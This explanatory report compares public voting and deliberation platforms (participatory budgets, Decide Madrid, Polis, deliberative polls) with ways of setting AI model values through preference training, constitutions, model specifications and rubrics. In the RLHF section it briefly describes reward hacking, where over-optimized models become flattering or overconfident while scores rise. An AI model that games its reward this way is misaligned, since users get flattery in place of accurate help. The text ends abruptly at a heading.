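# Lessons from Public Voting and Deliberation Platforms for Setting the Values of AI Models

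## What the platforms are and how an AI model gets its objectives

A public input process is any organized procedure that collects many people's views and turns them into a decision, a rule or a training signal for a computer model. Cities have run such processes for decades, mostly to decide how to spend public money. More recently, AI companies and researchers have tried using them to decide how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, should behave. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) argued for this use, saying that governments and other large institutions already used software to gather considered public opinion and that AI developers could borrow both the tools and the experience, though such borrowing was then at an early stage.

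In one hypothetical vote, a city with €200,000 to spend on a neglected park asks residents to choose among a playground, shade trees, a dog run and better lighting. In another, a company asks the public whether its chatbot should give an opinion, lay out each side's arguments or decline to answer when a user asks which party has the better tax policy. The city and the company are the organizers, the bodies that run the process and receive its result.

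### The kinds of platform

Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. The country's military dictatorship had ended four years earlier, and the Workers' Party had won the city's elections in 1988. According to McDonough (2026) in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, the party wanted to break a clientelist system, which traded public spending for political support and sent most of the money to wealthy districts. Residents met in their neighborhoods, helped set the parameters of the city budget, and decided on spending in areas such as sewage, transport, health and childcare. Other Brazilian cities were trying similar schemes, but Porto Alegre became the one later reformers cite.

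European cities use the term "participatory budgeting" for a much more limited procedure, which McDonough describes in four stages. Residents submit ideas, and officials check them against eligibility criteria. The ideas that pass go on a ballot, and their supporters may campaign for them. Officials then deliver the winning projects, sometimes with the people who proposed them. The money usually pays for one-off projects and makes up a small share of the municipal budget. Warsaw allocates €30 million a year, divided among a citywide pool, a pool for each of its 18 districts, and one for smaller areas within them. There is far less discussion than in Porto Alegre, and residents have no say over the main lines of the budget. Because the two institutions are rather different, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

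Even in a small case, the eligibility check limits what people can vote for. Suppose a teenager proposes a skate ramp for the park and an official rejects it because a water main runs under the site. That may be a good reason, but voters never see the ramp, and counting their ballots carefully can't change that. Agenda control is the power to decide which options people get to judge and how those options are worded and ordered.

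Citizen-proposal sites have no fixed budget. Any registered resident can post a proposal, others click to support it, and a proposal with enough support goes to officials for a reply or to residents for a vote. Madrid opened a well-known site of this type, Decide Madrid, in 2015. On such a site, a resident could post "light the north path" and look for supporters without waiting for the city to offer €200,000.

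Opinion-mapping software collects reactions to statements. In the best-known program, the open-source Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and an algorithm groups people who voted alike. The organizer usually enters some seed statements beforehand so that the first participants have something to vote on. Polis maps the opinion groups, showing which statements divide them and which find support across them. It doesn't select a winner, so someone still has to decide what to do with the results. The format is convenient for AI developers because a statement like "The chatbot should never tell people how to vote" already looks like a rule.

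Budget votes, proposal sites and Polis conversations are usually open to anyone who wants to take part, but a deliberative poll starts with a random sample. The organizer surveys the sample, gives its members briefing material, has them discuss the issue in small groups, and repeats the survey. The second set of answers is meant to show what the population would think if it had the same time and information. Deliberative polls are closely related to what McDonough calls mini-publics, small cross-sections of citizens who deliberate over several days and make recommendations. Organizers of mini-publics often select members by sortition, a lottery that is usually balanced to match the population's demographics.

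Some researchers have gone further and built an algorithm from stakeholders' votes. For example, a charity may have to decide many times a day which food pantry gets the next donation, which is too often to hold a vote each time. The researchers instead show donors, volunteers and recipients pairs of hypothetical deliveries and ask which they would choose. They fit a statistical model to each person's choices, and when a real donation comes in, the algorithm counts each model's prediction as that person's vote. Of all the platforms, this one is most like chatbot training, because in both, people judge a limited set of examples and software extends their judgments to cases they never saw.

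### How a language model acquires objectives

A language model is first trained only to predict the next piece of text, an objective that has little to do with values. After this stage, called pretraining, it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example of a large pretrained model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web page. Given the same words, a model with further training produced two tidy sentences about Bush's presidency.

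Developers call this further training post-training. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code and reward the model automatically, but no program can check whether a chatbot should volunteer a view on tax policy. On ethics and values, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." People have to supply that judgment, which they can do by comparing answers or by writing down what a good answer is.

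**Preference training** relies on comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects many such choices and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments. The reward model gives any answer a single number, r. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two numbers fixes how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

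P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then generates answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Roughly, the training maximizes

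average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the second term keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score, and β sets how strongly.

That restraint matters because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert describes how, with too much optimization, scores keep rising while the answers get worse, for example by becoming wordy, overconfident or flattering. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In both methods, people contribute comparisons.

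The public can therefore take part in preference training by comparing answers. Developers commonly pay contractors to do this, assuming that labelers' judgments in a controlled setting match what users want, which Lambert treats as an open question. In the chatbot vote, a panel of citizens would read pairs of answers to the tax question and choose one from each pair, without ever stating a rule. Any rule would be in the reward model's numbers, where the citizens could not read it.

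**A constitution** is a written set of principles for training a language model. In the original method, constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of the principles, and the developer trains it on the results. A model can also compare responses. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, a model receives the full constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, along with a prompt and several candidate responses, and must pick the best response according to the constitution. Such choices can replace many human comparisons, but the outcome then depends heavily on how good the principles are.

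The public can take part by proposing principles or voting on them, which Anthropic tried in 2023. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, but the one it published in January 2026 is a long explanatory text. Anthropic argues for this form on the grounds that a model that understands the reasons for a principle will apply it better in unfamiliar situations. Claude uses the text to generate training conversations, sample responses and rankings of responses. Anthropic sought comments on this version from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. A Polis-style vote produces short, separate statements that are easy to add to a list, but it is less clear how people could vote on several pages of reasoning.

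**A model specification** describes intended behavior without saying how to produce it. The main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which dates from 2024. It separates hard rules, which users and application developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI says it writes the document mainly for people, so that staff, users and policymakers can debate the same text, while Anthropic says it writes its constitution mainly for Claude. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The current version covers the issue in the imaginary chatbot vote. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

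The public can comment on the text, or judge sample answers that the organizer then checks against it. OpenAI reports making many changes after feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final wording, so public input is advisory.

**Rubrics** work at the smallest scale, scoring a model's answer to a given prompt against a list of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, regard a constitution and a rubric as the same sort of object at different levels of generality: the constitution applies before anyone knows the prompt, and the rubric applies to one particular prompt. In the simplest version, each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer, such as "The answer cites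 the correct theorem" (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026). A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies.

For the tax question, a rubric might give 5 points for setting out each side's main arguments, 3 for offering no opinion, and 2 for citing figures on both tax plans. An answer that gives the arguments and figures but ends with an endorsement scores 7 out of 10. An answer that gives the figures and no opinion, but leaves out the arguments, scores 5. Swapping the first two weights reverses these scores, so training pushes the model toward the second answer even though the criteria are the same. The public could suggest criteria or set the weights, and setting the weights may well matter more. *From Constitutions to Control* explores the technical side of this possibility, using rubric items drawn partly from Claude's constitution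 and weights that a developer can adjust.

Developers can combine these methods, for example by deriving rubrics from a constitution or by training a reward model on comparisons that another model made using the constitution. The public can also take part earlier in development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, see a place for collective decisions at nearly every stage, including whether to build the system for a given use at all, what data to train it on, and what standards it must meet before release. They observe that a small number of people typically make these choices now.

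### From participants to a finished model

Public input processes go through much the same steps on every platform, and each step can go wrong. Participants may differ systematically from the population they are supposed to represent, a problem known as turnout skew. The counting rule, which turns individual ballots into a collective result, may favor some voters over others. Most participatory budgets use the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. A newer alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget. Finally, the decision may lack legitimacy. Survey researchers use that word for people's acceptance of a decision as rightly made, while political theorists use it for whether the decision deserves that acceptance.

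| Step | The park vote | The chatbot vote |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Residents who hear of the vote and find the time | Volunteers from among the users, or a sample the company recruits |
| What they are asked | To choose among projects that passed the eligibility check | To choose among policies, principles or sample answers the company selected |
| How they discuss | At a neighborhood meeting, or not at all | In moderated groups, on an online platform, or not at all |
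| How views are counted | Usually by the greedy rule | By majority, by average rating, or by fitting a reward model |
| How people try to influence the count | Dog owners agree to vote only for the dog run | A party's supporters sign up in large numbers |
| How the result becomes an objective | No such step: the winning project is the result | Staff turn it into training comparisons, a principle, a line in a specification or a rubric |
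| What the organizer does with it | Builds the project, delays it or drops it | Trains on the result, edits it or shelves it |

Experience from cities bears on most of these steps, but not on how a result becomes a model's objective. Evidence on that has to come from AI projects. Participants also find it harder to see the effect of a vote on a model. A resident who voted for shade trees can look for them in the park, while a few conversations with a model cannot show whether a vote for balanced answers changed anything. Even a rule that faithfully reflects the vote may not produce the behavior it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because a model can behave differently in situations its training did not cover.

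Bachmann and colleagues describe an AI system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's question, each P is one stakeholder's stated preference, and Y is the answer. A system that ignores every preference still treats all stakeholders equally, so equal treatment doesn't show that they have any influence. They suggest comparing the answers the system gives with and without the public's input. If the stakeholders prefer the answer given without it, the input has made things worse.

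## Who takes part, and whether an unrepresentative turnout changes the result

A public vote can draw voters who are richer, older or better educated than the city without the wrong project having won. Suppose dog owners are 20% of a city's residents but 40% of the people who vote on its park. If 80% of dog owners want the dog run and 30% of everyone else does, the dog run has 50% support among voters and 40% among residents. Turnout skew has moved its support by 10 points. For any group and any project, the size of the movement is

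(group's share of voters − group's share of residents) × (support inside the group − support outside it)

or, for the dog owners, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If dog owners cared no more for a dog run than their neighbors do, the second factor would be zero and their eagerness to vote would change nothing. Even a 10-point movement leaves the winner in place if the winner was far enough ahead.

An organizer can measure how voters differ from the population fairly easily, by asking their age and education and comparing the answers with a census. Measuring whether that difference changes the result is harder, because it requires finding out what the residents who didn't vote would have chosen, and most of the research looks only at who votes.

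### Who turns out

Very few people vote in most participatory budgets. Doherty, Pavel and colleagues (2023), in *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?*, cite turnout of 1 to 3% in Spain, similar rates in Chicago's wards, and an average of under 2% of eligible residents in New York City over six years. When turnout is this low, a small group can have far more influence than its share of the population. If 2% of a city would vote anyway and a sports club brings in another 1%, the people it brings in cast a third of the ballots.

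Education is the most consistent difference between people who take part and people who don't. In the fifth edition of Warsaw's budget, people with higher education submitted 88% of the projects and cast 78% of the votes, according to an evaluation that McDonough cites. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech (2026)* reports the same pattern between cities in the United States, based on the number of people who speak at local government meetings per 1,000 registered voters. Of six city characteristics, the share of adults with a bachelor's degree best predicted this rate. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with roughly twice as many speakers.

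Differences in turnout between other groups are less predictable. Nyczepir's *Local Participatory Budgeting Might Not Be 'One Size Fits All'* reports on a study by the nonprofit Public Agenda of participatory budgeting in the United States and Canada, where more than 70,000 residents decided how to spend almost $50 million in 2014 and 2015. People with less formal education, people aged 18 to 44 and, in most communities, Hispanic residents were underrepresented. But low-income households and Black residents generally matched or exceeded their share of the local population, and women exceeded theirs almost everywhere. An organizer who checked only income would therefore have missed the gaps in education, age and ethnicity. The pattern also varies by city, and Doherty and colleagues cite research on Chicago in which Black residents were underrepresented among the voters.

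An organizer who counts only registered users can misjudge who takes part. *Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid* (Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues, 2022) evaluated Madrid's proposal site for the city council. The site had 668,244 registered users, about a third of whom had not given their age or sex. Among those who had, fewer than 6% were under 30, and 17% were 65 or older, compared with 23% of the city's population. Women outnumbered men among registered users, but 1,300 men and only 580 women had taken part in the site's debates. The city supplied no data on education or income, so this evaluation can't show whether Madrid shares Warsaw's skew. Only two proposals ever gathered enough support to reach a vote, so there were hardly any results that a skew could have changed.

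*Who Participates in Participatory Budgeting?* (Benzoni Baláž and Gašparík, 2023) compiles the age, gender, education and economic activity of all participants in the Czech city of Brno from the first vote in 2017 to 2021. The voters were not representative of the city's residents, and some groups had a disproportionate say in which projects went ahead. Because the data cover five years, the mismatch is less likely to have been a quirk of one campaign.

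Doherty and colleagues surveyed 1,446 residents of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The online panel roughly resembled the county's population, and most respondents had never had the chance to vote in participatory budgeting. Interest in it rose with education and income. Among people with similar education and income, Black and Latino respondents were more interested than white respondents, and younger people were more interested than older ones in every stage except the final vote. People who trusted their neighbors were more interested, and so were people who rated their streets and parks highly. The researchers had expected the most interest from people in run-down neighborhoods, since they had the most to gain.

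Interest is a weak guide to turnout, though. In the survey, 73% said they were somewhat or very interested in voting on projects, far higher than the turnout in any Chicago ward.

### The Rio Grande do Sul vote of 2014

The best evidence on whether an unrepresentative turnout changes the result comes from Rio Grande do Sul, the Brazilian state whose capital is Porto Alegre. The state runs the largest participatory budget in the world. In June 2014, each of its 28 regions had its own ballot of 10 to 20 projects, and voters could choose up to four. Residents could vote online over four days or in person on the last day, using identical ballots. Poll workers set up in shopping centers and health centers and approached people walking by. A total of 1,315,593 people voted, or 15.2% of the voting-age population. About 256,000 of them voted online and 1.06 million in person.

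An earlier vote in the state gave good reason to expect the two groups to want different things. *Effects of the internet on participation* (Spada, Mellon and colleagues, 2016) found that the online option raised turnout in that vote by 8.2%, mainly by attracting new participants, who tended to be younger, male, richer and better educated.

*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* ran two exit polls during the 2014 vote. Offline, 50 interviewers stood at polling places in Porto Alegre and approached the second person they saw finish voting, repeating this after each interview. They interviewed 1,924 people, a response rate of 95.5%. Online, every voter received a survey invitation at the end of the ballot, and 33,758 accepted, a response rate of 13.3%. The comparison uses only the 4,947 online respondents whose internet addresses were in Porto Alegre.

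Online voters differed from offline voters in education, internet use and income. Holding other traits constant, a voter with an undergraduate degree was 20 percentage points more likely to have voted online than one with no formal education, and a voter with a postgraduate degree was 39 points more likely. Daily internet users were 29 points more likely to have voted online than people who did not use the internet. Online voters were also richer, but the income gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education and the other traits. The online poll had a low response rate, which can distort such comparisons. An automated telephone survey on the day of the vote found the same pattern, but only about 2% of the people it reached completed it.

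Of the online voters, 68.7% said they would not have taken part without the online option. Of the offline voters, 77.6% said they voted in person because they did not know they could vote online. The website and the polling places therefore drew largely separate groups of people.

The researchers used official vote counts from nearly the whole state, rather than a survey, to compare what the groups voted for. For each of 440 projects, they compared its share of the online vote with its share of the offline vote in the same region. The shares matched closely, with the offline shares accounting for 84% of the variation in the online shares (R² = 0.84). The researchers also identified 44 projects that clearly redistributed resources toward poorer people, such as low-income housing. If privileged voters dislike redistribution, these projects should have done worse online. The estimated difference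 was only 0.14 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

A high R² doesn't guarantee the same winners, since a small difference can decide a close race. But online ballots made up only about 19% of the votes, so a project 2 points behind a rival offline would have needed to lead by more than 8 points online to overtake it. That is a large lead, because a typical ballot had about 16 projects and the average project received only about 6% of the votes.

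Why did such different people vote so similarly? The researchers consider several explanations:

- Roads, hospitals and police equipment may simply not divide people by class or education. Against this, even the redistributive projects showed no gap.
- Meetings of residents, civic groups and officials had already drawn up the ballot, and may have removed the projects on which people disagreed.
- People who bother to vote in an obscure budget process may share a public spirit that matters more than their demographics, or may be voting for the general good and have similar ideas of what it is. There is little direct evidence for either idea.
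- Voters may have known too little for their differences to show. No party labels guided them, few had heard much about the projects, and the most common comment in the online poll was that the state had publicized the vote poorly.

The researchers find the last explanation the most plausible, partly because voters seem to have relied on how the ballot presented projects. Among online voters, each additional 100 characters of description was associated with about 1 percentage point more of the vote. Moving a project from first to twentieth place on the ballot lowered its share by about 1.5 points, or a quarter of an average project's share. These estimates hold the project's offline share constant, so they measure only how much more strongly online voters responded to length and position than offline voters did. The researchers report that both effects also appeared offline, but they don't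 give their size.

If this explanation is right, the close match is less reassuring than it looks. Two groups that know little about the options and read the same ballot will tend to agree because of the ballot, whatever they would have wanted after some thought. The effects of position and length are too weak to produce an R² of 0.84 by themselves, but a well-known hospital or an appealing title could also sway both groups. The researchers expect larger differences in ordinary elections, where voters know more and have parties to follow.

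### What the absent residents would have chosen

The study compares two kinds of voter but has no data on the preferences of the 85% of adults who did not vote. In another telephone survey, most of these non-voters said they had never heard of the process. The online voters who would otherwise not have voted give some indication of what non-voters prefer, but unlike the non-voters, they took part once they could vote online.

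In the automated telephone survey, about 18% of non-voters had a degree, compared with 14% of offline voters and 25% of online voters. The average for all voters, weighted by the size of the two groups, was about 16%. On these rough figures, voters as a whole were no better educated than non-voters, probably because poll workers had recruited so many of them in the street. The vote therefore can't show how a skew as large as Warsaw's would affect the result.

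Doherty and colleagues came closer to surveying people who don't take part. They asked their Cook County respondents how they would spend $1 million on public spaces in their community, then sorted the answers into categories such as parks, lighting and sidewalks. People with little interest in participatory budgeting gave much the same answers as people with a lot of interest. The one statistically significant difference was that interested people mentioned streets and traffic less often. The question had offered streets, lighting and parks as examples, which may have made the answers more alike. A more serious problem is that the categories leave out location, and two people who both want sidewalks repaired may want it done on different streets. If turnout is concentrated in the better-kept neighborhoods, as the interest figures suggest it might be, the money could go to the wrong places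 even if voters and non-voters agreed perfectly about categories.

Clear cases in which unrepresentative turnout changed the result of a participatory budget are hard to find. The most promising candidate is an online exercise in Austin, Texas, which Gelauff and Goel helped the city design and studied in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023). From May 1, 2020, residents could move money between city departments in steps of $250,000, as long as they kept the total the same and cut no department by more than 5%. At first, fewer than 100 people a day responded. On May 25, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and within a week Austin was receiving more than 1,000 responses a day, overwhelmingly in favor of cutting the police budget. The combined budget that the researchers reported to the city reduced police funding by 3%, and the city announced a cut of 2.5%.

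Gelauff and Goel conclude that the swing was mostly not caused by a motivated group flooding an open process, because respondents' demographics changed too little to explain it. When the city repeated the exercise in 2021, the 1,237 respondents resembled those from before the killing, yet they still favored further cuts. In a follow-up survey, people also reported that their opinions had changed. This evidence is good but not decisive, because participants chose whether to take part both times, and two groups can match in age and race while differing in how strongly they feel about the police. White respondents were also notably more likely than Black respondents to support cuts, so the racial mix of respondents would have affected the size of the recommended cut even if it did not cause the swing.

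*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* cites two stronger examples from ordinary elections, with opposite results. Citrin, Schickler and Sides (2003) simulated full turnout in US Senate races and found that few winners would have changed, mostly because few races were close. Hajnal and Trounstine (2005) found that minority candidates regularly lost city elections because of low turnout. This difference fits the formula, because in the city elections the groups that stayed home wanted different winners from the groups that voted, and enough of them stayed home to change the result. By that reasoning, a city can worry less about unrepresentative turnout in a vote on benches than in one on policing. The tax question in the imaginary chatbot vote is probably more like the one on policing.

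### Recruiting a better cross-section

Organizers try to reduce skews in turnout because they can't be sure in advance that a skew will be harmless. Adding in-person voting is the most direct way to reach people who don't use the internet much. Marseille held its first participatory budget online in 2023–24, starting in its poorer northern districts, and officials later blamed the online format for the low turnout. For the second edition, the city added paper ballots and mobile ballot boxes. According to McDonough, more than 15,000 people voted, a substantial majority of them in person. Other things may have changed between the editions, but the result fits the Brazilian evidence. The added burden is mainly labor. Rio Grande do Sul needed three to five officials at each polling place, and exit-poll interviewers still found that some of the places on their list had not opened.

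Targeted outreach goes further by helping people develop proposals before a vote. Each year, South Dublin gives residents of one area €300,000 to spend. It sent community development workers to publicize workshops where a facilitator helped people turn complaints into proposals. Helsinki explains its process in languages including Somali and Arabic, and offers a card game that helps a group draft a proposal in 45 to 90 minutes. Such work is slow and hard to fit into an annual budget cycle. Some winning projects in South Dublin took several years instead of the promised one, and council staff told McDonough that the delays could damage residents' trust in the outreach workers who had persuaded them to take part.

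Choosing participants by lottery, or sortition, avoids relying on volunteers, but people can still decline the invitation. Ghent uses lotteries to fill neighborhood panels, which it balances by age, gender, nationality and household type. The panels discuss proposals with the applicants and advise on them. An evaluation of the first round found that the members were still disproportionately highly educated and aged 25 to 59. The city had not balanced the panels by education, but it had balanced them by age, which suggests that too few younger and older people accepted. The panels did bring in many residents who had never taken part in a city activity before, but a lottery admits far fewer people than an open vote and requires much more of each of them.

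### Weighting the responses

If recruitment leaves some groups underrepresented, an organizer can give more weight to votes from those groups. Gelauff and Goel say this would generally be unacceptable in a binding election, where each person expects one vote. They consider it reasonable in an advisory exercise, where it can show officials how the result might have looked with a different turnout, but they regard how best to do it as an open question.

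Suppose the company in the imaginary chatbot vote asks 1,000 volunteers whether the chatbot should lay out each side's arguments when someone asks about tax policy. Graduates are 40% of the population but 80% of the volunteers. To correct for this, the company weights each group's answers by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the volunteers.

| | Volunteers | Share of population | Weight | Support for the policy |
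|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 800 | 40% | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 60% |
| Non-graduates | 200 | 60% | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 40% |

Without weights, support is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. With weights, it is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, which is no longer a majority.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 60% of the result now depends on 200 people, each of whom counts as much as six graduates. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision, is

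(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500

Weighting has in effect halved the sample, from 1,000 responses to 500. For a random sample, that raises the 95% margin of error from about 3.1 points to 4.4. With a result of 48% plus or minus 4.4, the company can't tell which side has the majority. Weighting by more traits, such as age, region and party, usually makes the weights more uneven and shrinks the effective sample further. The company could cap the largest weights, but that would bring back some of the original skew. Weighting also can't correct for a group in which nobody takes part, because there are no responses to weight.

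Weighting also depends on having measured the right traits. Suppose two-thirds of the volunteers in each education group use chatbots every day, compared with one-third of each group in the population, and the company never asked about it. Among graduates, 70% of daily users and 40% of other people support the policy. Among non-graduates, the figures are 50% and 20%. These figures produce the support shown in the table. In the population, however, support is 50% among graduates and 30% among non-graduates, or 38% overall. The weighted estimate of 48% is therefore 10 points too high, and the company could not detect the error from its data. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would reduce the margin of error to about 1.4 points, but the estimate would still be centered on 48%.

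## Who decides what people may vote on

Even a perfectly representative group of voters can choose only among the options it is given. Changing those options can change the winner, even if nobody changes their mind and every vote is counted correctly. Suppose 100 residents vote on the park. Forty want the dog run, 35 the playground and 25 the shade trees, and everyone who wants the trees has the playground as their second choice. With all three on the ballot, the dog run wins with 40 votes. If an official removes the trees because their roots would damage a pipe, the playground wins by 60 to 40. If the official then accepts two rival playground designs, those 60 votes may split evenly, and the dog run wins again.

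Agenda control of this kind is harder to detect than turnout skew, because ballots don't show support for options that were left off them. It can also be unintentional, since people who design a website may not realize they are setting an agenda.

Organizers can shape the agenda by limiting the subjects people may raise, requiring a minimum level of support, checking legality and cost, merging or removing entries, cutting the rest to a shortlist, and choosing the order in which options appear. Madrid's proposal site, Decide Madrid, did little screening at the start and relied mainly on a support threshold.

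### What happened to Madrid's 28,000 proposals

Users needed only a title and a short description to post a proposal. The case study *Decide Madrid* (2020), which draws on documents and nine interviews with politicians, officials and users, reports that moderators removed only illegal content, such as incitement to violence. Proposals were supposed to fall within the city council's powers.

A proposal then had twelve months to win the support of 1% of the city's registered residents over 16, which was 27,064 people in early 2017 and 28,564 by 2022. If it reached that threshold, it went to public discussion and a week-long vote, which it could win by a simple majority. Cities can't hold binding referendums under Spanish law, so the council studied each winning proposal's legality, feasibility and cost before deciding what to do.

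The threshold was originally 2%. According to *Future Democracies* (Noguero, Congosto and colleagues, 2019), an account by Madrid's own participation laboratory, no proposal had reached that level by July 2016, when the council halved it at the suggestion of the party Ciudadanos. Two proposals then qualified, one for a single ticket valid on all public transport and the other for "Madrid 100% Sustainable", a 14-point environmental plan from a coalition called Alianza por el Clima. Both won easily in February 2017. Movilidad Eléctrica, a trade news site, reports that 188,665 people, or 89%, supported the environmental plan.

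Some accounts credit the site with two successes and others with one, because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposals posted from 2015 to early 2022 | More than 28,000 |
| Proposals that reached the 1% threshold | 2 |
| Proposals that won the public vote | 2 |
| Proposals that became city policy | 1 |

Sources disagree about what happened to the ticket. The GovLab, the research group that later evaluated the site for the city, reported in *Beyond Protest* (2017) that the council approved both proposals in May 2017 and posted plans for carrying them out. In their 2022 evaluation, Noveck and colleagues wrote that the city government had rejected the ticket. A news report by ESMARTCITY (2017) probably explains the difference. The council had agreed to press the regional transport consortium to create the ticket, since the decision belonged to the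 consortium, and residents got no ticket as a result. The environmental plan led to a list of just over 100 actions and, according to Noveck and colleagues, a new climate monitoring commission.

### Why support was spread so thinly

*Interactive Discovery System for Direct Democracy* (Aragón, Bermejo and colleagues, 2018) points out that both successful proposals were made on the day the site opened. The site at first ranked proposals by number of supporters and spread the list across many pages. The earliest proposals filled the first page, where more people saw and supported them, and later ones became almost invisible.

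The city then switched to the "Hot score", a formula from the discussion site Reddit that rewards support and newness. Reddit designed it for news, which holds people's interest for only a day or so, while a proposal in Madrid needed months to find 27,000 supporters. *Call For Democracy* (Aragón, 2019) explained that a proposal could keep its place only if its support grew exponentially. If support had to double daily, for instance, a proposal with 100 supporters on its first day would need 51,200 on its tenth, almost twice the 27,000 required. A revised formula favored proposals that had recently gained supporters, even if the proposals were old.

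It is unclear how much of the failure was due to the ranking. Aragón found that people in Madrid mostly supported recent proposals, as the ranking would predict. In Barcelona, where the site showed visitors a sample of proposals, support instead followed the days on which people had posted many of them. But the cities differed in other ways too. Aragón also cites research on the British government's petition site, where a list of trending petitions had a weak effect on users as a whole but a strong one on people who arrived at the front page with no petition in mind. So ranking matters most for people who are browsing, and a proposer with an organized following can bypass it by sending supporters a direct link.

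By the time of the 2017 vote, residents had posted 18,125 proposals and clicked "support" 2,314,601 times, according to Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Informe técnico*, the council's report on the ticket. That is an average of only about 128 supporters per proposal. The same clicks could have taken as many as 85 proposals past the threshold if residents had concentrated them perfectly.

Noveck and colleagues and the participation network People Powered partly blame duplicate proposals for the shortage of support. In 2021, for example, two users separately proposed stricter fines for people who don't clean up after their dogs, and each proposal attracted just over 1,000 supporters. Merging them would have produced at most about 7% of the number required. Aragón and colleagues searched the site for the Spanish word for trash and found 273 proposals. Thirty of these concerned the garbage tax and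 had 8,219 supports between them. Even if each support came from a different person, the total was less than a third of the threshold. Duplication made the shortage worse, but it didn't cause it in these cases.

The number and narrowness of the proposals seem more important. Medialab Matadero (2019), the city's citizen laboratory, observed that many were complaints or concerned a very small area. A request to repair one street can hardly attract support from 1% of the city, however badly the street needs it. A citywide threshold therefore favors citywide causes, especially those with an organization behind them. Of the later proposals the case study mentions, a plan for mass tree planting came closest to the threshold, but it expired with 20,602 of the 27,662 supporters it needed.

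Finland's parliament must consider any citizens' initiative with 50,000 signatures, which is also about 1% of the population. The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022) reports that 56 of the country's 1,000 or so initiatives had reached this number since 2012. One of them led to the legalization of same-sex marriage. Madrid has fewer people than Finland but had 28 times as many proposals for them to consider. The comparison suggests that a 1% threshold is workable when there are fewer proposals, though it is imperfect because national questions like same-sex marriage attract more interest than city ones.

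Support eventually fell so low that concentrating it on fewer proposals would hardly have helped. Residents clicked "support" 1,111,469 times in the last months of 2015 but only 32,226 times in all of 2020, which would barely have been enough for one proposal even if every click had gone to it. Noveck and colleagues suspect that the lack of results drove people away. That is plausible, although new websites often lose users anyway.

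### Officials and budget projects

Participatory budgets rely much more on officials. In Madrid's, residents first supported projects online for about two weeks. A commission of city employees then reviewed the popular ones, rejecting any that cost more than the available money or conflicted with a law, a regulation or an existing contract. According to the case study, about 130 civil servants from other departments occasionally helped with such evaluations. The city also invited people with similar projects to submit a joint one, so merging required their consent. The "most supported" projects went on to the final vote, but the GovLab noted in 2017 that the city had not said how many that was.

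Most submitted projects never get built. By 2019, Madrid residents had submitted more than 16,000 projects, and 844 (about 5%) had won. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a months-long selection process reduced more than 1,300 proposals to a ballot of 20 (about 1.5%). These figures put an upper limit on how many projects officials rejected at the eligibility check, but the losses have other causes too. Madrid's include projects that attracted little support or lost the final vote. Cambridge's include everything removed during shortlisting, which in most cities eliminates duplicates as well as unworkable ideas. Calculating the rejection rate would require the number of projects officials examined and the number they refused because of law, cost or feasibility.

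Madrid published both the approved and the rejected projects, with the officials' assessments, so residents could at least see why a project was rejected. This is better than the usual practice. *Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2026) describes this review stage as obscure and poorly documented in most cities, with committees often making decisions without clear objectives.

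Noguero and colleagues report that Madrid later declared only 11 of the 844 winning projects unviable, although it was still studying 465 others. This suggests that officials let few impossible projects through the city's check. The outcomes can't show how many workable projects they refused, because nobody tries to build a rejected project. Officials will hear later about an impossible project they approved but usually not about a good one they wrongly refused, which is a reason to expect too many refusals.

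Officials can also defeat a project without rejecting it, because they estimate its cost. One civil servant told the researchers that many leading projects lost support once people learned the price. If the estimate is too high, the resident's project looks worse to voters than it is.

### Predicting which projects will win

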